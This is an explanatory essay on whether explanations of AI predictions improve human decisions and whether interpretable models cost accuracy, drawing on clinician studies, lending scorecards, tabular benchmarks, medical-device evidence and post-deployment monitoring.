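Doctors might check AI predictions more carefully than online workers do, because they know more and have more at stake. The Hospitalist reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They also saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians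 were also shown image explanations of the predictions.

The researchers meant the bias to be obvious. The images showed the biased model focusing on X-ray features that had nothing to do with the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model cut this to about 62% without explanations and 64% with them. That difference could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave about 4 points of the 11-point loss.

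Other medical experiments give somewhat better results. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible melanomas with and without explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning.

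| Participants and advice | Accuracy with advice only | Accuracy with an explanation too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |

All four figures rise slightly, but only the dermatologists' gain is clearly more than chance. Even so, 20 dermatologists got worse and 22 stayed the same, while 34 improved. Results were also mixed among 13 studies in the review of AI-assisted decisions in medicine. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

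Developers of medical AI often don't test whether explanations change clinicians' decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside scans and found that none had done so.

### Explanations written by language models

A heat map shows the doctor which regions matter but not why. A language model can give a reason in plain English, which might be easier to check or just more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so they weren't simply rushing, but they may have spent the time reading the argument instead of checking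 the answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more encouraging. Written explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overruled wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gains are small, but they didn't come from people agreeing with everything, since there was no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice.

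The largest reported gain comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. Others had help from GPT-4, now an old model, which gave either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a single diagnosis.

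Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explained reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice. Those radiologists still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

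When both the diagnosis and the supporting text were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the full reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the short answer. The wrong cases weren't the same for both groups, but the similar rates hardly suggest that the reasoning exposed errors. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did much worse, adopting its wrong first choice 80% of the time when the supporting text was also wrong, although a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors from settling on one answer too early.

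Explanations may work better if developers train a model to write ones that improve people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this on the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers collected people's decisions, trained a simulator to imitate them, and used the simulator to train the model that writes the explanations. People recognised 60.8% of AI-written texts with these explanations, and no more than 50% with any of the five other kinds of explanation.

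The same experiment suggests that a language model is a poor substitute for human test subjects. With the untrained explanations, a language model in the role of a participant got 76.4% right, while people did little better than guessing. When the researchers trained the simulator on a language model's decisions instead of people's, people using the resulting explanations were more than eight points less accurate. A developer who tested explanations only on other AI models could badly overestimate how much they help people.

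### When do explanations help?

Explanations seem most useful when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. An AI showed people which exit a maze led to, and in some cases also drew the path. In a hard maze, checking whether the drawn path crosses a wall takes far less effort than solving the maze, and people who saw the path were less likely to accept wrong answers. In an easy maze the path made little difference, because people could check the answer without it.

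Few explanations of loan decisions make the model's answer easy to check, as a drawn path does. If an explanation cites a missed payment, the loan officer can quickly confirm it, but she still won't know whether the applicant will default, which is what the model predicts. The nearest equivalent to a drawn path would be an explanation that lets her spot a factual error, such as a payment that the credit bureau recorded against the wrong person.

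An explanation can also help by giving people information they didn't have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review-reading experiments by Bansal and colleagues, along with an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People can already tell whether a beer review is positive, so highlighting words in it added almost nothing. They are bad at spotting fake reviews, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions on that task. But on a task like that, the AI might do better alone. In one such experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, people got 51% right alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI got 87% by itself.

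To improve on the AI, people need to know something that it doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 69%. In identifying birds from pictures, people got 81%, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. Across all the experiments they analyzed, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when they weren't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research that found non-experts are more likely to rely on AI too much.

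The book review task in Bansal and colleagues' study fits this pattern. Most people working alone got the right answer on the reviews that the AI got wrong, and explanations raised accuracy on those reviews by 5%. People may have seen the AI make several obvious mistakes and become more careful.

When people have useful knowledge, giving them AI advice with an explanation may not be the best way to draw on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this approach with collecting the person's and the AI's judgements separately and then combining them, so that neither influences the other. In data from 1,423 people, the combined judgements were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one dataset, explanations gave expert dermatologists no gain over plain advice, but combining independent judgements added three points. The method did worse than advice with explanations only in detecting fake hotel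 reviews, where people were barely better than chance. If loan officers know things about applicants that aren't in the data, a lender could therefore ask the officers to record their own judgement before they see the model's.

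## Does choosing an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Post-hoc explanations can mislead, and a lender can avoid that risk by using an interpretable model, which needs no second method to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use such models whenever the stakes are high, and that they would usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so.

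### Rudin's argument

Many explanation methods build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. Any mismatch means the imitation is wrong about what the original does. For example, an imitation that agrees with the lender's network on 90% of decisions is wrong about roughly 10,000 of every 100,000.

Even an imitation that matches a model's predictions can calculate them differently. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Race correlates with both in the available data, so an imitation could use race instead and still predict the model's output fairly well. Anyone who read the imitation would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

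This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. A counterfactual explanation answers a narrower question and can be exactly right. But an applicant who received one would have to ask the lender her next question, whereas with a scorecard she could work out the answer herself.

Rudin says that simple models often do about as well as deep networks and boosted trees when the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as income or number of late payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. If that is typical, an interpretable model can end up more accurate because people can see what to fix. But this evidence comes from one researcher's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

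### Scorecards, trees and additive models

An algorithm can choose the points on a scorecard. RiskSLIM, which Rudin describes, looks for whole numbers from −10 to 10 that minimise:

(average of −log p over past loans) + λ · (number of facts used)

Here p is the probability that the scorecard gave to what actually happened, and λ is the penalty for each extra fact. For the lender, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

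| Fact about the applicant | Points |
| --- | --- |
| One late payment in the past two years | 1 |
| Two or more late payments in the past two years | 2 |
| Uses 30% or more of available credit | 1 |
| Accounts under 3 years old on average | 1 |

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − points))

The applicant the lender refused earlier has one late payment, uses 45% of her credit and has two-year-old accounts. She gets 3 points, which means an 11.9% chance of default, above the lender's limit of 10%. With 2 points the chance would be 4.7%, so fixing any one of the three problems would get her the loan.

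The best scorecard is hard to find because 20 possible facts, with 21 possible values for each, allow about 3 × 10²⁶ scorecards. According to Rudin, rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quick but tends to give inaccurate scorecards. Better algorithms rule out huge groups of scorecards at once and can finish within minutes if there aren't too many facts. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that leading solvers for one broad class of such problems have become 1,000 to 1,000,000 times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

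Decision trees pose a similar problem. CART, the standard algorithm from 1984, picks the most useful question, splits the data, and repeats this for each part without ever going back. It can overlook a question that only becomes useful after another one, and it can end up with far more branches than it needs. A newer method called GOSDT (generalized optimal sparse decision trees) searches for the tree that minimises:

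(share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ · (number of endpoints)

With λ = 0.01, an extra endpoint has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods that explicitly minimise a model's size take significantly longer to train.

An additive model is more flexible than a scorecard. It computes:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(age of accounts) + …

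Each f can be any curve, and the lender can print it as a chart. The income curve, for example, might rise steeply up to $40,000 and then flatten, which a plain weighted sum can't do. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns these curves by boosting. It cycles through the inputs many times, and at each input it fits a tiny tree that uses only that input to correct some of the remaining error. It then adds up each input's trees to get its curve.

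In a purely additive model, though, the effect of one input on the score never depends on the other inputs. Suppose a high card balance is a bad sign for someone with new accounts but harmless for someone with old ones. The model can learn this only if it has an extra term for that pair of inputs. EBMs can include such terms, but 20 inputs form 190 pairs, and a model with all of them would be hard to read.

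### Why might a simple model do just as well?

A dataset often allows many models that are almost equally accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set formally. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the error of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model with the lowest error. Then:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

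If L is the share of wrong answers and θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

Having many near-equal models means that a network's behavior in use depends partly on luck, but it also gives the lender a choice. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. As a rough illustration, suppose 5,000 simple models are scattered at random through F. If the Rashomon ratio is one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them is in the set is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. If the ratio is one in a million, the chance is 0.5%.

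The weak point in this reasoning is that simple models aren't scattered at random. They could all fail in the same way, for example by missing the link between card balance and account age. The formal proofs therefore assume that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. A lender can't easily check this assumption in advance, but it can try several very different algorithms on its data. If they do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

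Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why this might happen often with data about people. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that a lender can't predict from the application, such as losing a job. Suppose chance flips a share ρ of the outcomes. A model that would otherwise be wrong with probability e is then wrong with probability ρ + e(1 − 2ρ). If ρ is 30%, error rates of 5% and 10% become 32% and 34%, so the better model's lead shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.

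Noise also makes a flexible model more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the usual method of choosing a decision tree's depth produced shallower trees. If they are right, complexity helps least on the kind of noisy data that lenders and courts use.

### Predicting arrests and defaults

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS, applied to records from Broward County in Florida, produced this list instead:

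1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the two had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The list also requires fewer entries, so clerical errors are less likely. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the others, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

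But this comparison tells us little about deep networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. It may also have been easy to match. Vidal and Ferry cite a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid as evidence that such tools are no more accurate than people without expertise. The list is clearly easier to dispute, though, because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record.

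The credit comparison is closer to the lender's problem. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of default on home-equity credit lines and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on the contest's data.

### How large is the gap in newer tests?

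In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, including FICO's. The table shows the AUROC on four of those datasets after the researchers tuned each model and combined its best versions. CatBoost is a popular program for building boosted trees.

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | Best of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
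| Default on a home-equity credit line (FICO's data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Bankruptcy of a Polish company | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Whether a driver will use a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.852 |

On the two consumer credit datasets, the EBM came within 0.004 of the best model, no more than the typical variation between test splits. This supports Rudin's claim. Logistic regression did clearly worse, especially on the credit card data, so a lender that tried only the simplest interpretable model would overestimate how much accuracy interpretability sacrifices.

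On the other two datasets, the interpretable model scored lower, by 0.017 for bankruptcies and 0.045 for coupons. The gap was larger for some physical measurements. In predicting how loud an aircraft wing section would be, the EBM's typical error was 80% larger than the best model's. That fits the argument about random noise in the data, since wind-tunnel measurements depend less on chance than people's lives do. The coupon result fits less well, possibly because a coupon's appeal depends on combinations of facts, such as the type of shop and the time of day.

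Newer opaque models have pulled further ahead on average. A tabular foundation model is a network that has already trained on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives it past loans along with a new application, and it makes a prediction without any further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published a TabArena ranking of 99 entries, including these:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average shortfall |
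| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular | tabular foundation model | 1957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | tabular foundation model | 1859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | additive | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

A model's shortfall is the percentage by which the best model on each dataset has a lower error, averaged over all 51 datasets. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.80, and so an error of 0.20, a shortfall of 20.6% means the best model would reach about 0.84. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict how often one model will beat another. By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%.

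Elo ratings count wins but not their size, so a 0.002 lead on FICO's data counts as much as a 0.045 lead on coupons. The average shortfall also includes the physical measurements, where EBMs do worst. Still, Rudin's remark that no algorithm clearly dominates on structured data no longer holds for the average table. The FICO and credit card figures date from 2025, so the gap may have grown on those datasets too, although noise limits how far any model can improve.

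Most studies of foundation models compare them with boosted trees, not with interpretable models. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that foundation models typically gained less than one percentage point in accuracy on four datasets, while *TabTune* (2025) found a gain of two to four points. Both papers tested older networks.

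TabArena covers only data that researchers can fairly split at random, so it is a poor guide for a lender if next year's applicants differ from last year's. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes data split by time or by group. Based on the ratings that Cheng and colleagues report, Kumo-Tabular should beat CatBoost about 80% of the time on BeyondArena's classification datasets. Their ranking for these datasets doesn't include an EBM, so we can't tell from it whether additive models cope better or worse with such changes.

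A lender that wants an interpretable model should also try more than one kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared such models with each other on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions like the lender's.

### Images, effort and size

A scorecard would work poorly for photographs of skin lesions because it would have to give points to individual pixels. A pixel means nothing by itself, and if the camera moves slightly, the lesion falls on different pixels. A single instant of a sound recording is just as uninformative, and a word such as "good" can reverse its meaning after "not". Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and proposes making part of the network interpretable. A prototype network identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts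 of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from.

The similarity scores determine the answer, so they are more than a post-hoc explanation. But opaque layers compute these scores, so users can't see why the model counts two heads as similar.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) offers a similar compromise for tabular data. It changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If the model gives an applicant a 14% chance of default, the lender can list the past borrowers used in the average, and those who defaulted will hold 14% of the total weight. The modified model was about as accurate as existing foundation models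 on 55 datasets. The lender still can't see why the model treats those borrowers as similar to the applicant.

The lender's own network uses month-by-month transactions, which are closer to raw data than the facts on the scorecard. If it beats the scorecard, the extra data may be the reason, rather than the extra layers. An analyst could turn the transactions into meaningful facts, such as the number of months in which spending exceeded income, and give those to an EBM. But this takes skill and time. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Rudin argues that such work costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high, but concedes that many organizations have nobody trained to do it.

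Opaque models have become easier to use. In the results that *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports, CatBoost with full tuning took almost 700 times as long to train as the foundation model EXAONE-Tabular, which was also more accurate. Benchmarks may understate what an analyst can achieve, since Erickson and colleagues added no new features to their datasets and note that adding them could change the ranking.

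A model can also be interpretable in form but too large to follow. An EBM with 40 inputs and 40 pairs of inputs needs 80 charts, and seeing even eight weights made people worse at predicting apartment prices. TabArena's EBM scores come from averaging at least eight copies of the model, and the combined model is even harder to read.

As with a big decision tree, the reason for a single refusal can still be short. Rudin describes a model that refuses anyone who meets at least one of a long list of conditions, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments". A refused applicant needs to see only the condition she met, but an auditor checking whether the model treats people fairly has to read the whole list.

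### What is one percentage point worth?

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so a gap of 0.01 in AUROC is not the same as a gap of one percentage point in accuracy. The effect on lending decisions depends on the cutoff the lender chooses.

Suppose the interpretable model is one percentage point less accurate. With 100,000 applicants, it makes 1,000 more wrong decisions. If a bad loan loses the lender $5,000 and wrongly refusing a borrower costs it $500 in lost profit, the extra mistakes cost between $500,000 and $5 million, depending on the mix. Wrong refusals cost the lender less than bad loans, but they hurt applicants who would have repaid.

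A test on 10,000 held-out loans could detect this gap. One percentage point is 100 loans, and if the models disagree on 500 loans, the standard error of the difference is about √500, or 22 loans. But the test only establishes the gap for loans similar to the past loans it used.

Now suppose the data contain a fault. The credit bureau sends a zero when it has no information about late payments, and the model treats the zero as a perfect record. If the fault spoils K decisions, and being able to read the model raises the chance of finding it by q, the interpretable model makes fewer mistakes on average when:

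q · K > 1,000

q has to exceed 50% if the fault spoils 2,000 decisions, but only 10% if it spoils 10,000. Nobody knows q in advance, and it is zero if nobody looks. Epic's sepsis model used a fairly simple formula, but hospitals couldn't inspect it, and antibiotics remained one of its inputs.

The lender can also get some of this benefit without giving up the extra accuracy. It can train an EBM, study the curves, correct the faults in the data and then train the opaque model on the corrected data. Rudin recommends nearly the reverse, training an opaque model first to see how much accuracy is possible and then looking for an interpretable one that matches it. Either way, the lender learns how much the two models differ in accuracy on its own data. But if it deploys the opaque model, the EBM's curves can't reveal a shortcut that only the opaque model has learned.

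## Can tested performance take the place of explanation?

A lender that wants the accuracy of an opaque model could use the model without explaining it and rely on evidence that it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long accepted treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood.

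Treatments with a good explanation have sometimes done worse. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though researchers had reasons to expect them to work. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where people understand causes poorly, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get something in return for the lost accuracy.

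London also discusses a well-known counterexample, a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. Regulators should therefore approve a model only for specified tasks, as they approve a drug for specified conditions.

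But someone has to notice that the two tasks differ. A held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data got the extra care too. A doctor who could read the model would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and ask why.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) supports the argument with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people are justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A hospital could therefore trust reliable software to calculate chemotherapy doses even if its staff couldn't follow the calculation.

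They add that post-hoc explanations can't provide this trust. A heat map comes from a second program, so the doctor needs a reason to trust that program as well. This is a good objection to heat maps, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard.

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: comparisons with known answers and real measurements, checks that the results don't depend on arbitrary modeling choices, a history of use, and expert judgment. In *Response to our reviewers*, they add that trust comes in degrees and that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty could also count as evidence.

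A model's history of use is weak evidence that it works if nobody measured the results. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model by the time outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations can't confirm that a decision about one patient is sound. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor has to guess whether the network responded to what she sees there. Ghassemi and her colleagues would instead rely on thorough validation, including tests on data from other hospitals. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that studies of medical AI rarely include such outside tests. Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing a model for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust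 and accuracy*.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the objection applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation cites a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. They also argue that a hospital doesn't have to choose between testing and explaining, since it can do both. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation may let developers discard an implausible model before starting one.

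### How much testing does a claim need?

Suppose a company claims that its model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To get p down to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If the test does turn up failures, it needs more:

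| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The bound holds only for cases like the ones in the test. If a group makes up 1% of patients, a test of 30,000 includes about 300 of them, and 300 cases without a failure show only that the group's failure rate is below 1%, a bound a hundred times weaker than the overall one. If 5% of next year's cases are of a kind that the test didn't include, the model could fail on all of them, which would make its overall failure rate about 5%.

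Rare diseases require even more test cases, because only patients who have the disease can show whether a model misses it. If 6 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, proving that a model misses fewer than 1% of cancers requires it to detect 300 in a row, which means testing it on about 50,000 women.

A large test also can't make up for wrong labels. Epic's own test of its sepsis model was large, but it used billing codes to decide who had sepsis.

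For some claims, reading the model works better than testing it. The lender's first scorecard has three rows with three possible answers each, so there are only 27 combinations of answers, and anyone can check that a late payment never raises the score. To test the same claim on the network, the lender could add a late payment to the records of 30,000 applicants and find that no score rose, but there could still be exceptions in up to 1 in 10,000 cases. However, nobody can tell from reading the scorecard how many borrowers will default.

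### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for using an unexplained network comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

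The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. This is a tougher measure than the number of cancers found, because a program can raise that number by picking up harmless cancers but can prevent interval cancers only by finding those that would soon have caused trouble.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
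| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure passed narrowly, with the top of the interval just below the limit of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI lowers the rate, because the difference between about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be chance. The gain in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), and the radiologists had fewer mammograms to read.

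Nobody had to explain the network to get this result, so the trial supports London's position. But it tested a whole procedure, with particular software and Swedish radiologists, so we can't separate the benefit of the scores from that of the help in spotting cancers. The results also don't show whether fewer women will die.

The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026). On past mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version is probably better, but a hospital that buys it is relying on this comparison as well as on the trial.

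### How many medical devices have evidence like this?

Very few AI medical devices have been tested for whether they improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three had a trial whose main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which may itself never have had a clinical trial.

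The trials were also small. Nearly three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people, and even 500 cases without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup.

The count of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, and they list none that took place in a single country outside the United States. They therefore seem to have missed the Swedish trial, although it is in the registry they used and tested an FDA-cleared program. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only about 2% of devices. Some devices, such as software that speeds up image processing, may not need a trial of patient outcomes.

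Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. Companies had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

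A later study found a weaker link. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. But the devices also differed in other ways. For example, companies recalled products that combine software with hardware far more often than software alone. After adjustment, the recall rate for devices whose records didn't make clear whether a study existed was 1.39 times the rate for devices with a study. The 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

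Neither study shows that testing prevents recalls. Careful companies may both run more studies and build better products. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault, so a faulty device that nobody examines closely might never be recalled.

### Reliable where, and for how long?

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that a model can be reliable in one place and time but not in another. They imagine a model that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Patients from one area tend to have severe cancers because of a toxic factory there, and the model learns this pattern. When a scan is unclear, it favours a severe diagnosis for those patients, and at first it is right. Then the factory closes, and five years later the model's diagnoses are leading to unnecessary surgery.

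Doctors might never find out that an operation was needless, because a patient who recovers afterwards looks like a success and the hospital doesn't see what would have happened without the surgery. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomized trial, and not the evidence Durán and Jongsma list, would expose the problem.

Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way over time, while developers update models and some models change as they take in new data. They add that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator must know enough to guard against certain failures.

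A British study shows how quickly a good test result can go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, with slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the score at which the system flags a mammogram, so a hospital that skipped this trial run would have started with the wrong setting.

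### Monitoring after release

A trial run can't anticipate later changes, so whoever uses a model has to keep checking it. The lender could track three things:

| What the lender tracks | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, such as applicants' incomes | New kinds of applicants, or a data feed that starts sending zeros | A change in how likely the same applicants are to repay |
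| Outputs, such as the share of refusals | A sudden change in the model's decisions | Errors that leave the share the same |
| Outcomes, such as defaults | Lower accuracy on approved loans | Wrong refusals, and failures that are recent or rare |

None of these works well for a fault that was there from the start. If the credit bureau has always sent zeros for missing data, a steady stream of zeros looks normal.

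Tracking outcomes works well for detecting large changes. If 10% of loans normally default, a group of 1,000 loans should have about 100 defaults, give or take 20. If a recession doubles the rate, the 200 defaults will be obvious. But defaults can take a year or more to appear, and in that time the lender may have made another 12,000 loans with a model that no longer works.

Small changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the rate of a serious type of failure triples from 1 in 10,000 loans to 3 in 10,000. Over a year of 12,000 loans, the lender should expect 3.6 failures instead of 1.2, a difference that could easily be chance.

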